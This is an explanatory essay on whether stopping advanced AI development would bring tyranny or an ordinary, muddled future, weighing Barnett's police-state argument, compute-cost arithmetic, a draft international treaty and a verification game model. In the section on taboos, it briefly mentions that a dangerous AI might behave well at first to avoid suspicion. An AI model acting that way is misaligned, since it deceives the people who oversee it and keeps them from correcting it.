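# Would stopping AI lead to dystopia or to an ordinary, muddled future?

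## The question and its terms

Advanced AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work cheaply. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability. Some people who study these technologies think building them could kill everyone, and some of those people want governments to halt the work for decades or for good. A halt would deprive the world of whatever good advanced AI might have done. Some people who take the danger seriously also object that a world that managed to stop AI might end up under a tyranny, decay, or fall to some other disaster that AI could have averted. Other writers expect a much more ordinary future, in which one field of technology stalls and the rest of society carries on, imperfect and slowly improving.

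### The exchange of 2022 and 2023

The usual label for the forecast of an ordinary, muddled future comes from Jeffrey Heninger's essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published by AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop. Heninger posted it on 20 October 2023 in reply to four statements he thought were mistaken. Three of them came from a debate about pausing AI that the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, had hosted the month before.

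The oldest is a 2022 tweet by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. He wrote that either people work out how to make AGI go well or "we wait for the asteroid to hit". Heninger takes the asteroid as a stand-in for every other threat to human survival. The tweet is hard to read any other way, since the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an asteroid causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million. Altman gave no argument and did not mention a ban.

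Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects the future to be "short and grim" if AI never comes, with a better than 50% chance that within 100 years people end up "dead or careening towards Venezuela". He was thinking first of engineered germs, and then of slow economic and political decay. In the same passage he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. He still wrote that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much more likely to go well without adding much to the risk of collapse, and he did not treat the two numbers as a case for racing ahead.

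In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose warned that a global government strong enough to enforce a moratorium would "greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, itself an existential catastrophe". She discussed this risk only briefly and referred readers elsewhere for the argument, chiefly to Matthew Barnett, another contributor to the debate. Most of her essay concerns a pause that some countries join and others do not. In a later note she gave two separate objections to a global pause. She doubts that anyone can establish one that achieves what its advocates want, and she thinks that such a pause would do more harm than good if they did.

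Two of the four statements therefore depend on Barnett. He argued that to keep an indefinite pause going for long enough "we would need to create a worldwide police state", because otherwise the pause would fail in the long run. He did not accuse advocates of a pause of wanting this. He granted that a police state would be the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but said the arguments for expecting such a catastrophe had not yet persuaded him.

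The four "pessimists" have two different fears, though Heninger's essay makes it easy to group them together. Altman and Alexander worry about what happens to a world without AI, while Belrose and Barnett worry about the means of keeping AI away. Alexander thought it silly to fear that stopping AI would lead to a world dictatorship, since global treaties usually fail by going unsigned or by not working. Evidence against one fear may not weaken the other. For example, proof that light regulation is enough to hold AI back would answer Barnett but wouldn't reassure someone who expects an engineered pandemic.

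Heninger replies that all four make the same kind of mistake. They assume that only something dramatic could keep an important technology from arriving, as someone in 1978 might have assumed if told how few nuclear power plants the United States would build in the next 45 years. He expects something more like a regulatory ratchet, in which regulators repeatedly tighten safety rules and seldom loosen them. In the future he describes, society stays "clearly not optimal, but also far from dystopian", and parents can hope for at least marginal improvements for their children.

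His claim is more modest than it may sound. He offers it as an intuition that history makes plausible, and he concedes that effective bans take a concerted effort. He gives no probability for the muddled future, but he thinks the dangers Alexander describes come nowhere near a 50% chance of death or dystopia within a century, and that the boring outcome should get more weight. Someone who put dystopia at 30% and muddling along at 40% could agree with the title of his essay and still be very frightened.

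The forecast affects the decision about whether to stop AI. Heninger argues that if our descendants' lives will be pretty good and getting better, stopping AI may be worth it for their sake. The present generation has less reason to hold back from gambling on AI if those lives will be short and grim whatever happens.

### What the words cover

A *stop* is a halt to the development of more capable general AI that lasts for decades or longer, though existing systems may stay in use. A *pause* is a halt that those imposing it intend to end, either on a set date or when some condition is met. An *indefinite pause* has no fixed end date but need not be permanent. Barnett used the phrase for legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable expiry.

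These terms overlap because a pause is defined by what its makers intend, and a stop by how long the halt lasts. A law that a parliament passes as a pause can last fifty years and so become a stop. This is one reason people who favour a short pause and people who dread a permanent ban so often talk past each other.

Much of the 2023 exchange depends on how long a halt would last, though this is mostly left unstated. Altman's tweet and Alexander's "never" have no end point, although Alexander's probability covers only the first hundred years. Most of the halts that Heninger cites as precedents lasted about fifty years. He regards them as useful evidence about a pause of a century but very thin evidence about one of a thousand years. He also reports that Barnett thought a regulatory ratchet within existing institutions might hold AI back for fifty years, and that a thousand would take something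 more dramatic. The two men therefore hardly disagree about what is feasible for the first fifty years. They disagree about what it would take to continue after that. Heninger doubts that a police state would last any longer than ordinary rules that each generation persuades the next to keep.

A *dystopia* is a lasting and very bad condition of society, such as worldwide tyranny or irreversible impoverishment. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. A *muddled future* is one without advanced AI in which society stays flawed, keeps its ordinary institutions and goes on improving slowly.

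Dystopia and existential catastrophe are different things, although Belrose's permanent tyranny is both. Extinction is an existential catastrophe but not a dystopia, because it leaves no society behind. A world tyranny that fell after two centuries and left people free to rebuild would be a dystopia for everyone who lived under it, but it would not destroy humanity's potential.

Alexander's phrase about Venezuela fits neither definition well. A ruined economy and an authoritarian government are very bad, but countries do recover from them, and a country careening towards that condition has not yet reached it. His figure of 50% or more therefore covers both the death of everyone and declines that might be reversible. His 20% for AI covers the destruction of the world. Nobody can tell which course is safer by comparing the two numbers without first splitting the larger one into its parts, which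 Alexander did not do.

Stopping AI could also lead to outcomes other than dystopia or an ordinary, muddled future. Society might stagnate in comfort, collapse and recover, or hold off AI for thirty years and then develop it anyway, in better or worse circumstances than today's. An argument that a stop would not lead to dystopia is therefore only part of an argument that it would lead to the muddled future.

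### Three hard cases

Suppose that governments ban training more capable AI for fifty years, that the ban holds, and that life otherwise goes on much as before. Anyone now over thirty would be past eighty when the ban ended, and most of today's adults would not live to see it end. For this reason, one commenter on Heninger's essay was unsure that a fifty-year ban would be anything but a dystopia. He thought it at least arguable that another full turnover of generations would be almost as bad as extinction.

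This future is not a dystopia by the definition above. The word describes the state of a society, and the people in this one live and die roughly as their grandparents did. If death from old age were enough, every society in history would be a dystopia. The commenter objects instead that the ban deprives people now alive of the chance that advanced AI will arrive in time, go well and cure ageing. That loss may be very large, depending on how likely each of those steps is. Somebody can therefore accept every detail of Heninger's forecast and still oppose the stop.

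A society could spend ten thousand years with everyone fed, housed and free, while technology and living standards hardly improved. This is *stagnation*. It is neither a dystopia, since nobody in it suffers a very bad condition, nor a muddled future, since that requires slow improvement. Whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on whether it is permanent. Ten thousand years is short compared with the possible lifespan of humanity, and a civilisation that could start improving again afterwards would have lost time but kept its potential. If it could never improve again, the case for calling it a catastrophe would be much stronger, even though no one who lived through it would have noticed one.

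The same example shows a limit to the idea of muddling along. Income growth of 1% a year looks slow, but over ten thousand years it would multiply income by about 10^43, a number with no physical meaning for an economy on one planet. Even a tenth of that rate would multiply income some 22,000 times. Slow, steady improvement can therefore describe a century or a few centuries, but over much longer spans it has to give way to stagnation, decline or some kind of transformation. When Heninger writes of marginal improvements passed from parents to children long into the future, his description is sound only for the early part of that future.

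The last case, which concerns freedom, is a world in which inspectors may enter any large data centre and every maker of advanced chips must report its customers, while elections, courts and newspapers work as they do now. This belongs with the muddled future. The strict rules are an imposition on the firms that own the chips, and some of them would call the regime tyrannical, but the government does not watch and coerce its population at will, as a police state does. Heninger points out that governments already regulate many substances and objects, in ways that differ with the item and the danger, and he sees no reason why they could not regulate chips too.

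The case is hard because it might not stay as described. Today's leading models need a great deal of *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to build a model, which is expensive and fairly easy to track. *Algorithmic progress* means improvements in method that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If it continued until a home computer was enough, inspectors would have to look inside homes to enforce the ban. Barnett expects this kind of pressure to build. Heninger answers that algorithmic progress would slow dramatically under a long pause, as money and talent left the field. A stop could therefore begin in a free world with chip inspections, but the two men disagree about what that world would have become by year sixty.

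### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the argument about stopping AI mixes together questions that can have different answers:

- What would a deliberate stop cause?
- What is the world probably like, given that advanced AI never arrives, for whatever reason?
- What would enforcement of a stop demand?

Another comment under Heninger's essay distinguishes the "counterfactual" future without AI, which a decision to regulate would bring about, from the "conditional" future, which covers every way AI might fail to appear. Regulation could lead to muddling along every time anyone tried it and still be so rare that most futures without AI are ones in which an asteroid has knocked humanity back to the Stone Age.

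Advanced AI could fail to arrive for several reasons. *The future will be weirder than that* (2026), an essay about AI and animal welfare, describes two ways progress could slow. It could hit a natural wall, or civilisation could choose to stop building until it knows how to make AI safe. Societal collapse is a third possible reason, since a society without working factories can't train models. We can imagine a thousand futures for the coming century, with advanced AI never arriving in a hundred of them. The figures below are invented only to show the arithmetic.

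| Why advanced AI never arrives | Futures | End in ruin or dystopia | Muddle along |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, pandemic or asteroid wrecks industry first | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| The technology proves too hard | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Governments stop it on purpose | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| All futures without advanced AI | 100 | 68 | 32 |

Based on this table, a forecaster who knows only that advanced AI never arrived should give a 68% chance to ruin or dystopia. A government considering a stop would care about the 20% chance in the row for deliberate stops. An adviser who quoted the 68% as a reason against stopping would be blaming the stop for wars and asteroids that it did not cause.

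Even the 20% is not quite the effect of a stop, because governments that manage to halt AI may differ from other governments to begin with. They may have acted after an accident that had already damaged their societies, which would make a stop look worse than it is, or they may have been unusually good at cooperating, which would make it look better. The effect is the difference between the same world with the stop and without it, so it also depends on what advanced AI would have done if it had come.

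Alexander begins with the world in which "we never get AI" and a few lines later writes of banning the technologies that could change the game. He shifts, without saying so, from what a future without AI would be like to what stopping AI would cause. Part of his argument still holds, because his reasoning doesn't depend on this shift. The dangers he lists already exist, and he says he would normally spend little time worrying about them because he expects new technology to change the situation before they reach crisis level. On this view, stopping AI would do harm by blocking technology that would have averted those crises.

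That causal claim requires both that the dangers are on course for a crisis and that advanced AI is likely to relieve them rather than make them worse. Heninger disputes both premises, and he finds it unclear whether more powerful AI would reduce or increase the dangers from biology.

Barnett claims that a long enough pause requires a police state, which leaves open whether governments would build one. They might. They might also refuse, in which case the pause breaks down and the world gets advanced AI some decades late. Or the claim might be false, because rules, habits and a shortage of investors restrain the field without much force. Only the first of these is the dystopia that Belrose fears. Someone who accepts Barnett's claim and agrees with Alexander that governments are reluctant to enforce rules harshly should expect a pause to fail, and should worry about the state of the world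 when it does.

### Why the question has become practical

In 2023 this was mostly an argument among essayists. In 2025 researchers and campaigners proposed treaties against building superintelligence, and in 2026 the leading AI companies themselves began to ask for a slower pace. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that he called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down their work. He hoped to gain an extra year or two. Altman agreed almost at once. Anthropic's behaviour changed only later. On 5 November *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) carried a claim that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. *Anthropic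 CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that on 30 November the company put off pre-training its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns. Pre-training is the long and costly stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

A slowdown of this length is not a stop. The delay will last at least six weeks, and UA.News, in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), reports that smaller research projects at Anthropic continue during it. Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress on security did not satisfy him by January. Fifty years is more than four hundred times as long as six weeks and twenty-five times as long as two years. Barnett's argument about cheap computing does not apply to so short a period, and Alexander had endorsed short pauses from the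 start. Citing the dystopian forecasts against Amodei's extra year or two misapplies them, because they were never about so short a delay.

Some of the rules now under discussion could last much longer. *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, in the Chinese edition of UA.News, reports that Amodei wants a federal law barring companies from using a markedly stronger new model to improve the next one for an initial 60 to 90 days. A regulator could extend that period substantially. For the first 14 days after training any model, a company could use it only for safety work and similar purposes, not for research meant to increase capability. Amodei also favours a ban on training and deploying models above a certain level of capability unless suitable safeguards are in place.

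Hours after Amodei's essay of 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far a superintelligence may exceed human beings and raising the limit as safety methods improved. OpenAI added that it would rather forgo superintelligence altogether than give up human control to get it.

A limit that rises only when someone has shown that the next level is safe works as an indefinite pause on anything above it. Companies would barely notice the limit if the proof came quickly, but if it never came, the limit would become a stop that no legislature had voted for. UA.News notes that Amodei leaves the thresholds to a regulator, and that OpenAI has not said what role government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

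## Whether a lasting ban would need a police state

Barnett made his full case that a lasting ban would need a police state in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), where he put the chance that society imposes an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. His argument has five premises:

1. Any country that breaks the ban and builds advanced AI will grow immensely rich.
2. The cost of training such an AI keeps falling, because hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better.
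3. Controls on large computers therefore fail in time, since small computers will do.
4. After that, only intrusive worldwide surveillance and policing can keep the ban in force.
5. A regime of that kind does lasting harm, some of which outlives the ban.

Barnett thought a police state was plausibly the only way to sustain a pause for more than a few decades, though he said this was uncertain and depended on how well humanity can coordinate. He added that worldwide enforcement would probably require a world government, and that creating one might mean war with countries that refused to join.

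### How quickly falling costs would cancel a ban

Barnett estimated that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 floating-point operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. He based this on the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate of how much computing the human brain does. The figure assumes future methods that learn as efficiently as people do, so $1 million would not have bought human-level AI in 2023.

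One reader objected to that assumption, and Barnett replied that evolution cannot have given people much of a head start, because the human genome is small and the part that separates us from chimpanzees is smaller still. The brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts, which he took as proof that human-level intelligence does not need a data centre. Developers would need to train such a system only once, because they could then copy it easily.

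Two trends make it cheaper to train an AI to a given level of performance. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, and algorithms have improved faster. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated, with wide uncertainty, that the compute needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. For language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2024 estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year, or halves about every seven and a half months. This is an average, and progress sometimes jumps. The transformer, the design used in today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

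In Barnett's example, a worldwide ban raises the price of AI hardware by 1000%, to eleven times its original level. Prices would have to halve about 3.5 times to cancel that increase, because 2^3.5 is roughly 11. Hardware progress alone would do this in seven to ten years. If algorithms also kept improving at the nine-month rate, training costs would halve about 1.7 or 1.8 times a year, cancelling the ban's effect on them in about two years.

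Heninger gives no rate for the slowdown he expects in algorithms, so the last two rows below assume a tenth of the earlier speed.

| What keeps improving | Hardware price halves every | Compute needed halves every | Time to cancel an elevenfold price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 2–3 years | no change | 7–10 years |
| Both, at Barnett's 2023 rates | 2–3 years | 9 months | about 2 years |
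| Both, with the language-model estimate | 2–3 years | 7.6 months | 1.7–1.8 years |
| Both, with algorithms slowed tenfold | 2–3 years | 7.5 years | 5.5–7.4 years |
| Both, with both slowed tenfold | 20–30 years | 7.5 years | 19–21 years |

Hardware progress might well slow too. Another reader of Barnett's essay pointed out that a tenfold price rise would discourage firms from developing the chips at all, since large profits pay for their rapid improvement. But people would still want fast processors for video games and much else.

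Even if both trends slowed tenfold, they would cancel the price rise within twenty years. For the rise to last fifty years, both would have to slow about twenty-five-fold. Heninger's reply therefore supports a long delay, but it does not show that high prices could hold AI back for good. A lasting ban has to rely on something besides price, such as licences, inspections or a general unwillingness to do the work.

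### Surveillance of everyone

Barnett's picture of where this could lead comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed the *vulnerable world hypothesis* in a 2019 paper. It holds that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop crimes before they happen, no authority can make all states cooperate, and a few people would do terrible harm if they could. Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn, where a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. A simple way of building nuclear bombs at home might have been one.

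To show what protection against a black ball could require, Bostrom imagined a "freedom tag", a device that everyone wears around the neck and nobody may take off. It carries cameras and microphones, and computers interpret the recordings as they arrive. When the computers detect something suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches and listens, and can send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom offered this as an illustration of extreme preventive policing and did not propose introducing it now.

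The freedom tag guards against people using a recipe that already exists. At the start of a stop, nobody has the recipe for advanced AI, and finding it would take skilled people a lot of work. Heninger makes the same distinction in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, arguing that regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can stop an existing one from spreading. The tag becomes relevant if the recipe leaks, or if the remaining work becomes small enough for one person to do at home.

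In a series of lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, the investor Peter Thiel also warned that stopping technology would lead to tyranny. Drawing on the biblical figure of the Antichrist, he argued that a world government could win power by promising to save people from catastrophes, including one caused by AI. Barnett expects tyranny to result from the difficulty of enforcing a ban, whereas Thiel expects it to result from fear, which could happen even if a ban were easy to enforce. Thiel's argument is an interpretation of scripture and history, and it provides no way to estimate the odds.

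### Whether breaking the ban would pay

Barnett compares a ban on AI to the struggle against tax havens. Governments have a strong common interest in a high minimum tax on capital, but any country that undercuts the others attracts their money, so the havens survive. The reward for breaking a ban on AI could be much greater. He suggests that a country that broke it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

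This argument assumes that the AI works and obeys the people who built it, which supporters of a ban mostly doubt. One of them replied to Barnett that if a country grew rich from advanced AI without disaster, it would have solved the safety problem, and the reason for the ban would disappear. To a government that shares the fear, building advanced AI looks more like developing a biological weapon that would also kill its makers. Another reader added that dictators work constantly to stay in power and would not want to lose it to a superintelligence. Barnett answered that governments may never agree about the danger, that they already keep using fossil fuels while acknowledging the risks, and that one country breaking the ban would be enough to undo it.

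Heninger replies that policymakers do not know AI would make them rich. They only know that someone is telling them so, and the promise sounds much like the hype around other technologies. This reply was reasonable in 2023, but it gets weaker as AI earns more money.

A different critic thought the worry was pointless because a worldwide ban would never happen. The critic listed ten powers capable of competing in AI and gave each a 20% chance of agreeing to stop. If those chances were independent, all ten would agree with probability 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Someone else pointed out that they are not independent, because all ten governments would be looking at the same facts about how hard AI is to control. A frightening accident could move most of them at once. The critic still had a point about incentives, since the reward for defecting grows as more of the other countries hold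 back.

### What inspectors would do under a draft treaty

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In November 2025 they published a full draft of a treaty, so it is possible to compare an actual set of rules with Barnett's forecast. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body. The main rules are these:

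- Governments ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025.
- Developers report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve each one in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- People may go on using existing models, but may not give them large amounts of further training.
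- Anyone who owns a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a declared site that inspectors can visit.
- Inspectors track new AI chips from the factory to the data centre.

Owners would keep their chips, although some would have to move a small cluster into a larger data centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Nearly all of this would affect companies, since very few private individuals own 16 H100s.

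The scheme could work at first because, as Heninger points out, only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work at several stages of chip production. Inspectors would therefore have a short list of factories to watch. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100. Their limit of 16 is well below that, and they say it might have to fall to 8. To find clusters of that size, the police would go through sales records, question technicians who build data centres and investigate suspected smugglers.

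The rules on research come closest to what Barnett predicted. He argued that algorithmic progress comes mostly from small experiments and ideas posted online. Stopping it, he wrote, would probably require global monitoring on an unprecedented scale and a police force to suppress what people ordinarily regard as free speech. Scher and colleagues agree that a ban has to cover research, though they call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea. Under their proposal, governments would outlaw work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. They would check on researchers through interviews, intelligence gathering and rewards for whistleblowers.

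The disagreement is over how many people governments would have to watch. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments would watch one profession rather than the whole population. That would seriously restrict those people's freedom, but far less surveillance would be needed than if everyone had to wear a camera. This approach depends on the skills staying rare, and governments would have to watch more people if AI systems already in use could help amateurs do the research.

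The treaty needs the research ban because better algorithms would let developers get the same results with less computation. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a result that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 after about four years, and a developer could then get it from a run too small to report. At a tenth of that speed, it would take about 42 years. Scher and colleagues do not expect models trained with 10^24 operations and 2025 methods to be dangerous, so these are estimates of how fast the limits would go out of date, not of when disaster would strike.

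Cheaper hardware would also make a ban harder to enforce. The draft sets a fixed limit on a cluster's computing power, so more people could afford to exceed it as prices fall. If the $500,000 worth of chips needed to reach the limit halved in price every two to three years, a $2,000 home computer would reach it after 16 to 24 years. Governments would then have to inspect homes, stop manufacturers from selling chips this fast to the public, or require chips with built-in enforcement of the rules. Scher and colleagues reject monitoring consumer computers as morally undesirable and are unsure it is feasible.

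The other two options put most of the burden on manufacturers. In the podcast interview *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (Clearer Thinking, 2026), Malo Bourgon, the institute's chief executive, described a chip that would stop working unless it renewed a licence over the internet every month or so. He said that most of the hardware for this exists and that the main difficulty is stopping owners from tampering with it. Requiring such a licence for a home computer would still be an intrusion, and a government could abuse the requirement, but the chip would not record its owner's conversations.

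How intrusive a ban has to be also depends on when it starts. The draft restricts training and mostly leaves people free to run the models they have. If developers first trained a system that was dangerous merely to run, or one that could automate much of AI research, inspectors would have to control its use as well. Scher and colleagues say this would take more invasive measures. Such a system may already exist. Bourgon said in May 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model seemed at least as good as most of the world's experts at finding and exploiting flaws in software. He suggested that the United States and China start by agreeing to keep models with such abilities on company servers, with safeguards, and not release them for anyone to copy.

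Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse central data centres and lists of researchers, but argue that the present course carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule, because one to ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. If they are right, that is a strong reason to accept the treaty's risks, but it doesn't answer Barnett's claim about what a ban would eventually require.

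The harshest measures in the draft apply to countries that build superintelligence anyway. The coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other means of disrupting the work. Such escalation could lead to war without turning any coalition member into a police state.

### How long two rivals could afford the checks

Verification might become too expensive for governments long before it extended to private homes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of two countries that pause their AI programmes while their computing power keeps growing. One country starts six months behind. If it cheated while the leader kept to the pause, it would need twelve months to catch up, because it progresses mostly by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes.

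The gap in ability stays the same while both countries comply, but the computing power available to a cheat doubles every six months. The time a cheat would need to catch up therefore falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. This leaves the leader less and less time to notice the cheating and restart its own programme.

Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it. If the other side catches the cheat in time, both go back to racing. Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, where *p* is the chance of being caught in time. This falls to 2.5, the payoff from pausing, when *p* is about 32%. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without being nearly certain to catch it, but at that threshold a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

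As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep up the same chance of detection, and their costs rise. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, the difference between pausing together and racing. On Gan's assumptions the cost passes that level when the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, in month 18.9 of the pause. Other assumptions move the date:

| Change to the model | Last month in which both countries would keep to the pause |
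|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | the agreement never starts |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | the agreement never starts |

Gan says that these dates follow from chosen inputs and are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The model also can't be extended over decades as it stands, because computing power that doubled every six months would double a hundred times in fifty years. Growth in computing power shortens the catch-up time, so governments could keep that time from shrinking by capping the number of chips as well as the size of training runs. Such a cap would cost industry more than the draft treaty would, but officials would enforce it at factories.

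Fear of AI weakens the agreement in one respect. Gan also tries a version in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather tolerate cheating than race, so its threat to restart is not believable at first. It becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then lasts until month 10.4.

When checks become too expensive in this model, the two countries go back to racing rather than build ever larger surveillance systems to save the pause. The model counts only the money spent on monitoring. It leaves out losses of freedom and military secrecy, which would give governments more reasons to abandon the pause.

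### Whether governments would choose tyranny over AI

One of Barnett's critics granted, for the sake of argument, that an indefinite pause would require totalitarianism. The critic still thought that campaigning for a pause added little to the risk of totalitarianism, because "people and states will almost certainly prefer not-pausing to totalitarianism".

Barnett replied that about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, that totalitarian governments ruled Germany, the Soviet Union and China in the last century, and that modern states have grown for two hundred years. These facts show that tyranny is common within countries, but a global police state would require tyranny nearly everywhere at once, including in places where voters can remove a government that goes too far.

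His estimate of a 10% to 50% chance of an indefinite pause can give a rough idea of the added risk. If governments chose a police state over letting the pause lapse in one case out of twenty, a figure invented for this example, stopping AI would add 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points to the risk of worldwide tyranny. Somebody who thought one in three more realistic would get about 3 to 17 points, which is far too much to ignore.

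In his 2008 essay "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising in the next thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. His guess covers every possible route to such a government, and he did not base it on bans on AI.

Caplan thought totalitarian regimes weakened when leaders who no longer believed in them took over, and when people could compare their lives with those in freer and richer countries. A world government would remove that comparison, so it matters who enforces a ban. If rival states inspect one another, as in the 2025 draft, people would still have many governments to compare.

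Cheap surveillance may arrive whether or not anyone bans AI. One reader of Heninger's essay expected that within ten to twenty years governments would use networks of drones to police large areas, and that the practice would spread because people like less violent crime. If so, it would be unfair to blame a ban for the surveillance. But it would also weaken Heninger's appeal to history, because earlier governments had no such tools. A state that already watched everyone could forbid AI research at little extra cost, and it would have less to fear from an uprising. Stopping new AI would not remove these tools, since existing systems could stay in use.

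Barnett cites East Germany as evidence that the harm would last, because people there are still substantially more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians. This shows that political habits can outlive a regime, but a lasting difference in how people vote is far from irreparable damage. The East German police state fell after forty years, and its people have lived in a democracy ever since.

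### Twenty, fifty and a thousand years

A twenty-year ban would not need a police state. For most of that time, the relevant chips would come from a few factories and sit in buildings that inspectors could find, and the researchers to watch would number in the tens of thousands. The draft treaty would still intrude on those researchers and on the companies that own the chips. But it is more likely to fail than to create a police state, because a major power could refuse to join, a secret project could succeed, or rivals could stop funding verification. Even Barnett places the danger after the first few decades.

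The problem gets much harder over fifty years. At the historical rate of progress, ordinary home computers would pass the draft treaty's limit between year 16 and year 24. Governments could restrict what manufacturers sell, but limiting the whole consumer market would be far more unpopular than limiting data centres. The outcome would also depend heavily on how well the research ban had held, because even at a tenth of today's pace, algorithms would improve about a hundredfold by year 42.

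Social pressure might help enforce a ban. Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that a proposal like his institute's need not become an "international police state", and that he would not want to live in one. He said tens of thousands of people have the skills to edit the genes of human embryos, yet hardly anyone does it, because other scientists shun those who try and funders drop them. Barnett doubts that AI will attract such a strong taboo. Well-funded companies are already trying to build it, few people feel disgust at a chatbot, and the chips used for AI also run video games. An AI with dangerous aims might also behave well at first, so people would see no reason for the taboo.

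A police state is therefore a real possibility by year fifty. But governments could keep the ban going without one if they can still control the firms that make chips and if most researchers accept the reasons for the ban. If both conditions failed, Barnett's argument would apply in full, and governments would have to choose between mass surveillance and letting AI go ahead.

No one has much evidence about what makes institutions last a thousand years. In Heninger's account, people build an institution that lasts for a generation and then convince the next generation that it is worth keeping. If they fail to convince the next generation, he thinks the institution's power makes no difference, because even a police state depends on an elite that believes in it. His example is the fall of the Soviet Union, though he admits that he is simplifying.

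A thousand years is about forty generations. If each one had a 95% chance of keeping the ban, the ban would have a 90% chance of surviving the first two but only a 13% chance of surviving all forty. Even at 99% per generation, it would have about a one in three chance of failing at some point. Barnett is right that ordinary rules would probably not last that long. The same arithmetic applies to a police state, unless it can maintain the ban without persuading each new generation to support it.

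Caplan thought future technology might make a lasting police state possible. A regime that could screen people's genes for obedience, or keep one ruler alive for centuries, would have less need to win over each new generation. Without tools like these, a thousand-year ban would most likely end when some generation stopped believing in it, even if a police state enforced it.

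## Whether a world without advanced AI is heading for collapse

Even if governments could hold AI back without oppressing anyone, other dangers would remain, and they lead Alexander to expect a "short and grim" future. He thinks people will most likely kill themselves with synthetic biology, which means designing and building organisms to order. If they don't, he expects a combination of economic and technological stagnation, increasingly illiberal government, falling fertility and genetic decline to impoverish the world and corrode its institutions. He says these slower dangers would take a few generations to become a crisis. Besides AI, the only technology he knows of that could change the situation by then is genetic enhancement, which he thinks would be even easier to ban.

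Alexander did not divide his 50% among these dangers, but others have estimated several of them, and their figures are far from his.

### Engineered pandemics

Biologists can already order stretches of DNA from a supplier and use them to rebuild or alter a virus, and as methods improve, the work takes less skill and simpler equipment. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord said that very few people want to release a catastrophic germ, but that as more people become able to, the chance grows that one of them will want to. He also worries about accidents, including in gain-of-function research, where scientists make a germ deadlier or more contagious to study it. Credible investigations are about evenly split on whether Covid escaped from a laboratory, and Ord was surprised that this kind of research had carried on much as before.

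In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that such figures are meant to show the right order of magnitude and are not precise. In the 2024 talk, he said none of his estimates had moved far and gave no new ones. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the news about pandemics was mixed.

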